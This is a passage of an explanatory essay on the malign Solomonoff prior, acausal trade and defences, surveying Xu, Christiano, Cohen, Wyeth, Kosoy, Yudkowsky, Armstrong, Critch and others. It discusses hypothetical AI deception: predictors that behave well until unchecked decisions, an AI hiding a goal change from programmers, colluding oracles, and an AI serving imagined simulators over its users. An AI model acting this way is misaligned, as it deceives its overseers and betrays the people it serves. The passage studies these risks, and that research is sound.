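3. They look for places where somebody uses the prior to make important decisions, and work out what data that person will have seen.
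4. They guess which part of their universe the program reads its output from, and reproduce the data there. The program predicts correctly and keeps its weight, while many of its rivals make mistakes and drop out.
5. When an important decision comes, they output whatever will lead the person to decide as they want.

People on Earth could do this too, in principle. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 for each hour in which there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. People could choose what this program predicts by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight in the prior, so they would look for something to control that a shorter program might read.

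Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then misleads need not be longer than one that always predicts well, because it contains no instruction to switch. The agents evolve from simple laws and think of the strategy themselves, so the strategy adds nothing to the program's length.

Another objection is that civilisations want different things, so their efforts should cancel out. But one civilisation may dominate, because a program's weight falls quickly with its length. If its program is only 7 bits shorter than each of the others, it has 128 times the weight of any one of them. Xu adds that a hundred equally simple civilisations could each intervene with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely interfered with one another. They would then depend on acausal cooperation, which makes it difficult to find and trust partners.

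### Counting the bits

The correct hypothesis is that the data come from a particular sensor in the real world. A program that expresses this hypothesis must include the laws of physics, the starting conditions and a pointer to the sensor. The pointer may be long, because it has to pick out one camera on one planet and specify how to convert the camera's recordings into bits.

A malign hypothesis has to specify the agents' universe, where to read its output, and which of their many possible targets they are imitating. The agents can save bits on the last two by using whichever output location is easiest to describe and ignoring targets that don't matter. Christiano points out that a robot's camera matters more than most places on Earth because decisions depend on it, but is no easier to describe. If only one target in a quadrillion were worth influencing, ignoring the others would save about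 50 bits.

Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, which saves only 10 bits. But the agents can also concentrate on people whose version of the prior gives the agents' own universe an especially short description. If that is true of between one in a million and one in a billion universes, they save another 20 to 30 bits.

The table gives an invented example.

| Part of the description | Honest hypothesis (bits) | Malign hypothesis (bits) |
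|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 300 | 200 |
| Agents evolve and try to influence the prior | 0 | 20 |
| Where to read the output | 200 | 80 |
| Which target the agents are imitating | 0 | 190 |
| Total | 500 | 490 |

The malign hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, so the odds in its favour are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. More data won't change these odds as long as both hypotheses predict it correctly. When they first disagree, the predictor will be about 99.9% confident in the malign prediction. If somebody then checks and finds it false, the malign hypothesis is ruled out, and the error uses only about 10 of the 500 bits that the guarantee allows. If the malign hypothesis had been 10 bits longer, the predictor would have been 99.9% confident in the honest one. The outcome depends on a small difference between the lengths of the two hypotheses, which are both large, and nobody knows how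 to measure either length.

Xu used Conway's Game of Life to estimate how short a program could be and still specify a universe with agents in it. In this game, cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. People who compete to write short programs have coded it in as few as 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading the output, for a total of perhaps 16 bytes, or 10 to 1,000 to be cautious. By contrast, someone using the prior for an important decision would have given it at least a million bytes of information about their situation.

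Xu concludes that any program that fits this information must be at least a million bytes long, which leaves a malign program plenty of room to specify a universe whose inhabitants care about this particular decision. But the honest program must also be at least that long, so these figures don't show which is shorter.

### Could the agents find the output?

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, objected that the agents couldn't know how to influence the output. In the usual mathematical model, a program works in one place and writes its output in another, which it never reads back. The agents live in the workspace, so they get no evidence about what is in the output. For any rule that writes a 1 when they do something, an equally simple rule writes a 0, and even intelligent agents have no basis for guessing which rule applies.

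Cohen also doubted that they would want to deviate. If they thought someone was running their universe only because its output matched some data, most of them would want it to keep matching, since a false prediction could end their world.

Christiano replied that the honest hypothesis faces the same odds. Almost all rules for reading a universe produce garbage, and very few of the rest read one particular camera. Suppose a fraction 2^(−1000) of all rules read that camera, while 2^(−600) read the most energetic events in the universe. Agents who can control those events then have a 400-bit advantage. They can also use many locations at once, and they lose nothing by ignoring the rules they can't influence. If a civilisation had a 1% chance of trying this, the description would grow by only about 7 bits.

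Cohen also considered a rival program that picks out important predictions directly and imitates them, without agents that could betray anyone. He estimated its length at about 30 bits, beyond what both programs need. For the version with agents, he estimated 18 bits for them to evolve, 18 for the output not to start before they evolve, 40 for a good guess about how to control it, 15 for the decision to imitate important predictions, and 5 for the decision to deviate later. The total is 96 bits, 66 more than the direct program, which would leave the agents with a negligible share of the weight.

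Cohen's ranges were wide, though. He thought the guess about the output might take 18 to 150 bits, and lowered his central estimate from 40 to 25 after Christiano suggested a shorter method. A program could search many possible worlds for patterns that agents had built to be found. Christiano thought it extremely likely that this search would be easier to specify than a search for important predictions. Cohen's first impression was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. But even 8 bits would make one hypothesis 256 times as likely as the other, so the exchange left the main question open. Christiano's reply doesn't show that the agents win, only that their ignorance doesn't rule it out.

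### Agents that can't compute the prior

The August 2024 post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. Since no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, the agents inside a program can't use it, and they can't simulate anyone who does. At best they can simulate people who use some practical substitute.

A practical substitute would probably favour fast programs, because its users can't wait forever for an answer. The agents' program may be short, but it is very slow because it runs a whole universe to produce a few predictions. It would have little weight in any prior that people could use. So the agents have little influence over the practical substitute, which they understand, and they can't work out how to use the influence they have over the exact prior.

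They could also run into trouble by simulating themselves. If the substitute includes the program that contains them, their simulation of it will eventually contain a copy of their own world that runs more slowly than the original. The copy may not reach the moment when someone reads their output until after that moment has passed in their own world.

A commenter replied that the agents don't need to simulate everything, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit that, without simulating the government. The commenter agreed that the agents couldn't outperform a predictor that made perfect use of its computing power, but said that real algorithms usually fall short of this.

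The post's author answered that rough approximations are unreliable when a system refers to itself. The thin layer of air next to a wing strongly affects the forces on the wing, so a model that omits it can be badly wrong. Similarly, pretending that agents can compute the prior may assume away whatever prevents them from controlling it. No one has produced a detailed model in which agents with realistic limits both understand a prior well enough to steer it and have enough weight in it to succeed.

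### Does more data remove the danger?

In a review of Xu's post, John Wentworth argued that the error guarantee is more reassuring than it seems. Agents lose weight whenever they deviate from accurate prediction, so they can't keep their influence over a computable world forever. If people train the predictor on enough data before they rely on it, the malign hypotheses should be gone, but nobody can calculate how much data is enough.

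The guarantee also fails if the world contains the predictor or reacts to its predictions. For instance, someone could run a copy of the predictor to learn its predictions, then make the opposite happen every time. Wentworth concluded that malign hypotheses are a symptom of a broader problem, which is that Solomonoff induction doesn't properly handle predictors that are part of the world they predict. He expected that solving the broader problem would solve this one too.

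Christiano wasn't convinced. He thought malign agents needed only some important decisions on which people get no feedback, and a way to recognise those decisions. The agents could then predict honestly everywhere else and never lose any weight. He agreed that the malign prior doesn't matter if people can check every important prediction and can recover from a disaster once they discover it.

Christiano also agreed that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. It requires a predictor to be much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, which people would want to avoid anyway. Another reviewer complained that nobody had tried to count the universes containing agents among programs of a given length, or the people those agents could influence.

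### Wyeth's partial change of mind

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes how he went from being sceptical of the argument to taking it more seriously. He had thought that if the Solomonoff prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, people should probably believe they are in one, in which case nobody is attacking them. Several researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat, persuaded him that the prior is wrong in a specific way.

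People know that anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it, but Solomonoff induction doesn't assume this. Under its prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so a hypothesis on which they come from a robot's camera needs extra bits to specify that source. However, a civilisation that wants to influence decisions will simulate only decision-makers. Once a program has specified that civilisation, much of the description of the observer needs no extra bits.

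Wyeth calls the world where people use the prior Predictoria and the world of the agents Adversaria. In response to his earlier criticism, Wei Dai had imagined that both have the same laws of physics and differ only in how they began. Adversaria colonises its universe and builds a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. The two descriptions have these lengths:

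- real Predictoria = laws + its universe's starting conditions + pointer to the planet
- a reconstruction = laws + Adversaria's starting conditions + pointer to the reconstruction

The laws cancel out, and Adversaria's technology needs no separate description because it develops when the program runs those laws forward. If the remaining terms are about equal, each reconstruction has about as much weight as the real planet, and together the reconstructions have far more.

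Wyeth doubts that a trillion copies would have a trillion times the weight of one. Picking out one object from a trillion takes about 40 extra bits, which reduce its weight by a factor of about a trillion. So the copies would help as much as Wei Dai suggests only if pointing to each of them took no more bits than pointing to the real planet.

The simulation hypothesis loses weight each time Adversaria could interfere but doesn't. Suppose people in Predictoria expect a 10% chance of interference at each pivotal moment if they are in a simulation. Each moment without interference then reduces the hypothesis's weight by a tenth, and 66 such moments are enough to erase an advantage of 1,024 to 1.

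Wei Dai had replied in advance that Adversaria could reuse its computing power. After interfering in one simulation, it could stop that simulation and start another from the point the real Predictoria had reached, so there would always be new simulations in which it had not yet interfered. Wyeth answers that each of these hypotheses must also specify the moment of interference. He takes pivotal moments to be those with short descriptions, which limits their number. For example, at most about two million moments have descriptions of 20 bits or less. Pivotal moments must therefore become rarer over time, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation.

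That may take a long time, because the number of bits needed to specify a moment grows very slowly. Going from the millionth hour to the two-millionth adds only about one bit. Wyeth therefore accepts that fear of Adversaria could influence people for many years, especially around important decisions.

He still sees many obstacles. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there on its own, since a program that described intelligence directly could use that description to point to the observer in Predictoria. This probably has to happen fairly early, because a late moment may take too many bits to specify. (Xu thinks that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, but the agents would still have to be ready at one of those times.) Adversaria's inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and want to use it to influence other mathematically possible universes, which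 Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with other civilisations like theirs, even though none of them can compute the prior they would all be acting through.

Predictoria has to meet some conditions too. Its universe must be computable and preferably simple, because Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include a complex one. Its predictor must also be able to work out what Adversaria wants, or it can't choose actions that would please Adversaria. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

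### Telling the predictor that it is part of the world

If the problem is that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume the predictor is inside the world, one repair would be to add that assumption. The honest hypothesis would then no longer need extra bits to explain why the data come from a predictor's sensor, so the malign hypotheses would lose much of their advantage.

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor considers this repair and finds that simulators can still influence the predictions in another way. Suppose the humans' predictor gives equal weight to every place in the universe where a predictor like it has received the same data. Aliens could build many such predictors, give them that data, and follow it with a message of their own. Most predictors with this data would then receive the aliens' message next, so the humans' predictor would expect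 to receive it.

Ruling out simulations as unreal wouldn't help, because the aliens, with many galaxies to spare, could turn real planets into "zoo" Earths and use nanobots to control what happened at important moments. One could give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, as with the stakes in Matolcsi's war. But a predictor that hadn't yet learned anything about the universe would need to know which parts of it mattered. If it wrongly thought an empty region was valuable, the aliens could give their zoos control of it. Taylor was pessimistic about finding the right measure.

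A commenter suggested that an agent with the right values wouldn't need a separate measure, because it would automatically care more about decisions with larger effects. But if the agent learns its values by predicting what a human teacher will do, simulators who can alter that prediction can also alter the values it learns.

### Faster, random or finite priors

Another option is to penalise slow programs. Under a speed prior, a program loses one extra bit of weight each time its running time doubles. A program that takes 2^200 steps to evolve a civilisation and make its predictions would lose 200 bits, far more than the savings in Xu's estimates.

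But a hypothesis could reason about the aliens without simulating their universe. Taylor thinks this reasoning could be both short and fast, so she doesn't expect a speed prior to solve the problem. A commenter asked how such a hypothesis could predict what the aliens would say without simulating them, and why it would ever have more weight than the same hypothesis without aliens. Evan Hubinger has argued that a program chosen for its speed might search for and run other programs that weren't chosen for speed.

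Xu suggests making the prior unpredictable. Its users could let very precise historical data determine the programming language, so that distant agents would have to simulate all that history to find out which universes the language made simple. The agents would find it harder to concentrate on users whose prior favoured them. This defence fails if some civilisations have enough computing power to simulate the history, or if civilisations can coordinate so that each covers some of the possible languages.

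In a comment on Wyeth's post, one reader described a version of cut-off induction that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, which makes it computable. Its guarantee is similar to that of induction without the cut-off. If a k-bit program within the limits predicts well, the total error is at most about k bits more than that program's.

Another commenter pointed out that the time limit would usually exclude a full simulation of our universe, which takes too much computing to run. To succeed, cut-off induction would have to find some efficient predictor, which might have goals of its own. The first reader was content with any computable method that predicted well, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a malign predictor that makes few errors in total and times them carefully.

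*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two common defenses of the Solomonoff prior conflict, because computable approximations don't always converge. The first defense is that the choice of programming language doesn't matter, because all versions of the prior converge as they receive more data. The second is that the prior's lack of computability doesn't matter, because approximations exist. People who use an approximation may therefore be stuck with whatever advantage their choice of language gives to particular agents.

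### Changing the decision theory

An agent might deter the inhabitants of simple universes with a policy of ignoring malign hypotheses, just as it can deter simulators by ignoring their threats. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed that the malign prior is mainly a problem for agents with a poor decision theory.

Another replied that the agent needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory, and that malign hypotheses aren't marked as malign. The agent may notice only that its model of the world now predicts disaster for every action but one. A policy of refusing threats doesn't help if the agent mistakes the threat for an ordinary fact about the world.

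The first reader's policy might work for an agent that can inspect its hypotheses and see which ones contain simulators. Christiano favours a related approach, in which an agent doesn't use induction to predict its own experiences, only to work out how its decisions affect the things it values, wherever they are. Malign hypotheses could then dominate its predictions of what it will see next without dominating its choices. He adds that the problem returns if the agent defines its values through its own experiences, for example by learning what a particular human wants.

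### Kosoy's physicalist agents

In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argues that the attack threatens any AI that prefers simple explanations, is clever enough to study which civilisations arise in simple universes, and is "cartesian". A cartesian agent's hypotheses are directly about what it will observe, so each one needs a bridge rule to connect the physical world to those observations. A malign hypothesis can have a much shorter bridge rule than the true one. Kosoy therefore thinks it is a mistake to blame the peculiarities of the Solomonoff prior.

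Kosoy illustrates this with a highly intelligent being whom seven wizards summon to save their world. It easily works out the laws of that world, but can't explain why it is the summoned being rather than a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It then realises that many simple universes contain civilisations that would want to simulate a world like this from its point of view. It decides that these simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards. A milkmaid would have much less reason to believe she was in such a simulation, since nobody would gain much by deceiving her. So, like Matolcsi's oracle and the farmer, an AI and its users could both reason well and still disagree.

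Kosoy's alternative builds on infra-Bayesianism, which lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. In a simple example from AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a predictor assumes that every odd-numbered bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, when in fact a third of them are 1s. With an ordinary prior that contained only the first possibility, the predictor could never learn the second, but a set of distributions can include both. This helps an agent whose world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe exactly.

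*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, applies infra-Bayesianism to agents that are part of the world. Its hypotheses are about physical states and the results of computations, instead of what the agent will observe. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform works out which computations the physical universe is running, and the agent can locate itself by finding its own program among them. The agent no longer needs bridge rules to translate physical states into its observations, so malign hypotheses can't gain weight by using shorter ones.

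Kosoy says that this removes their "astronomical advantage" without removing the hypotheses themselves. An AI might then be safe if it stopped and asked for help whenever plausible hypotheses disagreed. Christiano doubts that the improvement is large enough. He thinks the agents would still save bits by concentrating on important decisions. A malign hypothesis that is 30 bits shorter than the honest one is favoured by about a billion to one, and an AI that asked for help over one-in-a-billion doubts would be asking almost constantly.

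Kosoy asks what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one couldn't. Kosoy also suspects, but hasn't proved, that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, which would protect users from an AI with stranger beliefs than theirs. A cartesian AI that learned physicalist reasoning by itself might do so by forming a hypothesis that was itself an agent with the wrong goals.

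### Would it affect real learning systems?

Training an AI favours some patterns over others, even though it does not involve running every possible program. Xu notes that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks. Christiano thinks a network's implicit prior is poor, so it might be easier for training to produce an agent that reasons from a better prior than to arrive at good predictions directly. Such an agent could predict well as long as doing so served its goals. Christiano said it was unclear how serious this would be in practice.

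Taylor observes that a large enough convolutional network, which applies the same small set of numbers many times, could run the Game of Life and so could in principle contain a simple universe. Christiano thinks that networks that don't reuse numbers this way are probably safe, because each step of computation needs its own numbers, so a long simulation can't have a short description.

Real networks are far too small to evolve a civilisation, but Kosoy's version doesn't require this, because a capable AI could use general reasoning to infer what simulators would want. One reader of Kosoy's review found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, and doubted that such an argument could ever persuade someone to stab a relative. Kosoy replied that people know little about other universes, and might feel differently if the simulation hypothesis explained the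 exact values of physical constants that nothing else could.

A commenter on Wyeth's post expected something like common sense to protect the first superintelligent systems from malign priors. The commenter thought these systems would reason much as people do, using many rough rules instead of one fixed prior, and would consider malign priors, among other problems, before adopting a more formal method. This is plausible, but it assumes that training gives the systems good judgement about strange arguments as well as the ability to follow them.

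The part of the argument that carries over most easily is that training could produce a system that predicts well because it has goals, and that behaves differently when nobody can check its answers. This part doesn't depend on distant universes. The system's designers would face the same difficulty as users of the Solomonoff prior, because good average performance wouldn't reveal the few cases where it planned to deviate. Wentworth thinks the designers mainly need to know which answer they want in any kind of case the system could recognise, so that they can train it on examples. Christiano replies that they must also find the relevant cases, because otherwise the first mistake could be catastrophic.

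## Should an agent refuse to think about distant agents?

Blackmailers and simulators usually need victims who think about them. In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Yudkowsky therefore proposed building the first advanced AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". He would make an exception only if people had very strong reasons to trust the AI's values and robustness. He didn't think the ban would make the AI much less useful, because he knew of no task that requires an AI under human direction to think about distant superintelligences.

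Two of his reasons are that such thoughts could convince the AI that it is in a simulation, and that they could expose it to blackmail. For example, the AI might model another AI that wants only paperclips, and conclude that it must immediately adopt the same goal and hide the change from its programmers, or the other AI will do something terrible. His other two reasons concern the modelling itself.

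### Running someone else's mind

An AI that simulates a hostile mind in detail runs that mind's reasoning and then uses the output. If the simulated mind realises it is being modelled, it can choose outputs that influence the modeller, such as a false prediction or a persuasive argument. Yudkowsky thinks the simulated mind could escape in any number of ways. He thinks an AI should avoid running a hostile superintelligence inside itself, just as any sensible person would avoid having one nearby.

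The other hazard is mindcrime, Yudkowsky's term for harming sentient minds inside one's own computations. If an AI simulates an alien civilisation in enough detail, the inhabitants may be conscious, and any wars or famines in the simulation would then cause real suffering. An AI that tested 1,000 hypotheses, with 100 runs of each and a billion inhabitants per run, would create 100 trillion minds. Nobody knows how detailed a simulation must be before its inhabitants can suffer, so the AI couldn't be sure of staying below that level.

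Both hazards shrink if the AI reasons in general terms, for example by asking what civilisations tend to want without simulating one. But general reasoning may be enough to make it vulnerable to blackmail or simulators, so this precaution doesn't replace the ban. Yudkowsky adds that an agent is safe to the extent that it can't model a dangerous mind or consider theories like FDT.

### Could designers enforce the ban?

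Ordinary questions can lead to the subject of distant agents, even for an AI that refuses to think about them. One example is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens in a galaxy with billions of stars. Civilisations might be rare, destroy themselves or stay hidden. To compare these explanations, an AI has to consider what advanced aliens, and any AIs they built, would do.

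Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently advanced AI would naturally think about distant agents. To prevent this, its designers would have to exclude a factual question from its reasoning and remove its incentive to ask it. The incentive may be harder to remove, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to find out what could affect its success. If it can't think about distant agents itself, it might build a helper that can.

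In the comments, Christiano called the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He thought it would matter only if speculating about aliens were a far better way to get a powerful AI than the research people were already doing. That would mean AI development on Earth was extremely slow, a scenario he considered a dead end for other reasons. He also thought that an AI with that much computing power would almost certainly be thinking about how to think. Its designers would then need it to judge its own robustness accurately, a problem they have to solve anyway. He also worried that warnings that sound crazy would make people less willing to listen to better-founded ones.

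Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't start with this problem with people who already found the subject hard to take seriously. But he had in mind an AI whose designers gave it goals that keep it from using most of its power. Suppose it has 1,000 units of computing power but aims to use only 10 on any task. If it uses those 10 to model a hostile mind, that mind, which doesn't share its restraint, may try to take the other 990.

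This reply shows how a small simulated mind could threaten a larger one, but it doesn't show that designers could stop a capable AI from thinking about distant agents. A ban on such thinking is most plausible for a system with a narrow job, such as designing drugs. Developers of general-purpose systems may already be too late to rely on ignorance. The language models that Kundu and colleagues tested produced superrational arguments without special training, so developers would have to remove ideas the models had already learned.

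### Does ignorance protect an agent that others can predict?

Distant agents can still make predictions about an agent that never thinks about them. Whether the agent's ignorance protects it depends on how they want to use those predictions.

Ignorance protects against threats in much the same way as a policy of refusal. A threat can't influence an agent that will never think of it, so a blackmailer who predicts this has no reason to make one. But the ignorance has to last, because a threat that takes little effort to carry out can be worth making even if the target will probably never think about it. An agent that mostly avoids the subject but has no plan for what to do if it comes up could therefore be a better target than one that has thought about threats and decided to refuse. Ignorance also doesn't deter someone who threatens everyone.

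An agent that refuses to think about distant agents can't lose by helping distant partners who don't reciprocate, because it doesn't help them in the hope of a return. It also can't be the one to concede in a commitment race, though it may make demands that conflict with other agents' demands. Anthropic capture fails if the agent never considers who might be simulating it, but malign hypotheses could still mislead it.

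In exchange for this protection, the agent gives up the gains from trade that Oesterheld hopes for. Suppose trade would increase what the agent achieves by a fraction g, but thinking about it carries a probability h of losing everything. Thinking is then worthwhile only if

(1 − h) × (1 + g) > 1

which means that h must be below g/(1 + g). The gains in Treutlein's two models ranged from 0.6% to 93% for the cases described earlier. An agent that expected 93% should accept up to a 48% chance of ruin, while one that expected 0.6% should accept less than 0.6%. These limits apply to an agent that must choose once and for all. If it could abstain for a century and then trade for a billion years, with the same gains each year, the delay would cost it only about one part in ten million of the gains.

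### Oracles that reject every deal

Armstrong has designed an AI that can think about distant agents but refuses all deals with them. It is a kind of oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A random event has a small chance of erasing its answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle earns a reward only when that happens, so it has no direct reason to manipulate its readers.

Two oracles of this kind could still cooperate against people. Suppose each oracle's answer has a 1% chance of being erased before anyone reads it, and each oracle can give either an honest answer or one that would lead its readers to build a hostile AI. If people read only the second oracle's harmful answer, the hostile AI can reward the first oracle for having given a harmful answer too. The first oracle then earns a bonus in the 0.99% of cases where only its own answer is erased, and gives up some reward in the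 0.01% of cases where both answers are erased. It gains on average if the bonus is more than 1/99 of the reward it gives up.

Making the first oracle follow CDT doesn't prevent this. If the second follows FDT and each knows the other's code, the second can commit to the harmful answer. The first sees this commitment, and its best response is now to give a harmful answer too.

Armstrong's oracle reasons in two steps instead:

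1. It works out what everyone else would do if its own procedure gave some harmless default answer wherever they ran or predicted it.
2. It treats their conduct as fixed and gives the answer that is best for it.

If the first oracle gave the default answer, the second would gain nothing from giving a harmful one. The first therefore expects the second to answer honestly and does the same, as though nobody had offered it anything.

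This stops one-sided cooperation and removes the usual reason for acausal blackmail. It also protects people from deals that would benefit the oracle at their expense. But it doesn't fully deal with commitments, because the second oracle could pretend that it would give the harmful answer whatever happened, or an earlier agent could have built it to do so. Armstrong's oracle has to detect this, much as other agents have to recognise former bullies disguised as rocks.

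The method also fails for oracles that care about what happens after people read their answers. Several such oracles could each add one piece of a dangerous message, after seeing the earlier pieces, if they expected the resulting AI to reward them all. Even CDT oracles would do this. The design suits only a system with a very limited job. An agent that used it would defect against its own copy and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it would try to build a successor that reasoned differently.

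Simulators remain a problem, because an oracle that doesn't know which copy it is may choose what would be best for all its copies. Armstrong suggested telling the oracle that it is the one in a particular box, and to act as if it were even if it isn't. A commenter objected that simulators could give their copies the same instruction. Armstrong then proposed making the oracle assign zero prior probability to worlds in which another AI is simulating it. He thought this would work against most superintelligences, though not one that could simulate the whole reachable universe. The commenter pointed out that designers would have to build in such a prior from the start, and couldn't add it to an ordinary trained model by mentioning it in a question.

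### Norms instead of trading partners

Critch believes that acausal trade involves no powerful information hazards that remain after careful reasoning, and that the distress it causes comes mainly from dwelling on the worst possible trades. He recommends asking what norms a great many civilisations could accept, instead of imagining one counterpart who might turn out to be a basilisk. He calls this acausal normalcy and thinks that moral philosophers have long been doing something similar.

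Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence or a computer firewall. Under these norms, on a cosmic scale, civilisations would get each other's consent before visiting or filling another's region with copies of themselves. Someone who could influence another's beliefs would use that influence to make them more accurate. He also expects most civilisations to want norms that give everyone time to reflect before accepting them.

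Critch thinks civilisations could agree by means of short proofs, and points to a result called Payor's lemma. Let x mean "both civilisations keep the norm", and let □x mean "there is a proof of x". Suppose each keeps the norm if it can prove that a proof of x would guarantee x. It is then provable that

□(□x → x) → x

and x follows in a few steps:

1. If x is true, it is also true that x holds if there is a proof of it. So x → (□x → x).
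2. A proof of x can therefore be turned into a proof of that conditional. So □x → □(□x → x).
3. By the civilisations' rule, they then keep the norm. So □x → x.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof, so □(□x → x).
5. By the same rule, x is true.

The proof takes little effort, but it relies on a fact about how both civilisations make decisions. Humans can't prove any such fact about aliens, so for humans the lemma shows only that agreement is possible.

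Wei Dai asked why distant civilisations would settle on norms when each could work out its own values and merge them with everyone else's into a single utility function. Critch replied that they would need norms about boundaries before they could merge safely, because there is more than one way to combine utilities and some parties might exaggerate their preferences to gain influence. Wei Dai also suspected that many distant agents are unaligned AIs that other civilisations built by accident, which would make their norms even harder to guess. Another reader asked why aliens would treat humans well when humans have so little to offer in return.

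Critch's approach reduces the danger from any single extorter, because the agent no longer tries to satisfy one imagined counterpart. It also avoids both hazards of detailed simulation. But an agent can still make sacrifices for a norm that hardly anyone else keeps, and two civilisations that adopt different norms can clash like Kokotajlo's two AIs. People would at least lose little by following the norms Critch names if he is wrong, since they have ordinary reasons to respect one another's boundaries. These norms don't protect against malign hypotheses, and Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey them automatically.

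### Waiting until one can reason well

An AI could also put off acausal trade until it understands the subject. A CLR post from 2025 explains why this is harder than it sounds, using an imagined conversation between two copies of an extremely capable AI. The copies have secured humanity's future and are discussing what to do about distant agents. One puts the probability that superintelligences who love pointy shapes decide as it does at 0.213. The other asks why it trusts the reasoning behind this estimate. The first answers that its methods have worked before, but this was only where it could check the results. The copies then turn to their developers' views from 2030 and try to "idealize" them, but can't agree on what that means.

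CLR uses the term "wisdom concepts" for ideas that help determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake but that nobody can check objectively. Its list includes decision theory, how to set a prior, how to count copies of oneself, and how to allow for possibilities one hasn't thought of. An AI could do well on every measurable task and still handle these badly. If people leave these questions to AIs with poor initial attitudes, later generations may inherit the mistakes. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) likewise warns that attitudes to decision theory aren't self-correcting, so future AIs' views may depend on those of earlier AIs and humans.

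Kimi K2.6's shift towards CDT during training is a small example of how this could happen. Training can therefore change models' views on decision theory while developers postpone their own thinking about it. Handing the research to current models isn't an easy solution either, because DiGiovanni has found them mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about bargaining methods, even with a lot of background material.

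An AI might also make the wrong kind of commitment to wait. Suppose it promises to do whatever the wisest version of its original self would have wanted, and defines wisdom partly by the principles it originally used to set priors. If it later decides that reasoning from priors was a mistake, the promise still binds it to those principles.

Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) concerns which of its own later conclusions an AI should trust. Bas van Fraassen's principle that a rational agent always endorses its future opinions could let a bad argument influence an AI before the AI has heard it. Suppose an AI thinks that a year of thought about simulators would leave it certain either that it should obey them (a 30% chance) or that it shouldn't (70%). If it trusts all its future conclusions, it must already be 30% confident that it should obey, even if a bad argument is what would convince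 it.

Demski wants to train AIs to trust a conclusion only if they would reach it legitimately. Signs of legitimate reasoning include valid logic, assumptions that many people accept, no agenda behind the argument and no equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. By these standards, an AI should disregard beliefs that it would acquire by manipulating people or taking control of its own training. Demski doesn't expect a simple theory of legitimacy, and cites malign priors as one reason even Solomonoff induction isn't enough. AIs and people would have to improve their understanding of legitimacy together.

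Demski acknowledges that this could fail if they missed one important kind of manipulation. He hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would help to correct the omission, but one commenter replied that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict and could lead to different outcomes. Arguments about simulators are an especially hard test. Matolcsi's oracle recommends surrender although nobody has lied to it and it has no agenda of its own, so its reasoning might look legitimate.

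Another commenter proposed letting one part of a system explore dangerous ideas while keeping those ideas away from the parts they might corrupt. That could limit the damage from a bad argument, but the isolated part could still run a hostile mind or make simulated people suffer. Its findings would also be useless unless some reached the rest of the system.

Waiting to think about distant agents prevents an AI from giving away resources or yielding to threats before it can judge them, provided that it actually waits and others expect it to. Waiting also avoids premature commitments. But if a threatener expects the AI to give in once it starts thinking about distant agents, waiting doesn't remove the incentive to threaten it. It also doesn't keep malign hypotheses out of the predictions the AI makes in the meantime.

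### Research on acausal safety

A few researchers use the name "acausal safety" for work on preventing such mistakes. In 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk asked donors to support research on acausal interactions, which it described as "possibly a crucial consideration" for people who care about the long-term future. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes an "overseer's manual" for preventing high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade. The group had written the manual for internal use and summarised it that year for collaborators in what it called the acausal safety community. The post on wisdom came out of this work.

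There was also a proposal to fund a separate team to try to make AI systems less susceptible to acausal exploitation and better at cooperation. Its supporters worried that AIs would otherwise start out with naive views about decision theory. Little experimental work exists yet. Chan did the research on prediction between models during a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers.

CLR had limited capacity. Its managing director and research director were both new in 2025, and the research director left that August. The group made community building a lower priority after other staff left. It planned to hire a community coordinator in 2026, whose duties would include coordinating acausal safety research, and sought $400,000 for its overall budget.

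By December 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed two agendas that covered most of its work. The first concerns the personas that language models adopt, including malicious ones. The second concerns safe Pareto improvements, which the group had recommended a year earlier both for acausal safety and for conflicts between AIs in general. Acausal safety was not one of the two agendas.

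## Can threats be made less harmful without refusing to bargain?

An agent that can't prevent threats may still be able to limit the damage when someone carries one out. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in unpublished work in 2016. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of research on the subject, Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

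### Burning $100 instead of spending it

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. Alice, a competitor, tells the agent she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she goes ahead, she loses $100 and Bob's reputation suffers, so both are worse off.

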